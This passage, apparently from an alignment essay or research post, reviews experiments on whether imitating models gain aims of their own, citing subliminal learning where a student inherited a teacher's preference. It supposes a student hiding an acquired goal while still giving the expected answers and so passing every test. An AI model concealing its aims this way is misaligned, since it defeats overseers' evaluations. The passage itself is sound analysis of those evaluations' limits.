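None of these experiments shows an imitator acquiring aims of its own because those aims were simpler than the target's. The closest result is from subliminal learning, where the student model acquired a preference, but it got that preference from the teacher.

The experiments were not designed to detect unrelated aims, and a student that had acquired one but kept giving the expected answers would have passed every test. A long-term goal would not help an image classifier or a network that tracks the state of a two-state machine. The language models could in principle have had goals, but the researchers tested them for a preference they had put into the teacher.
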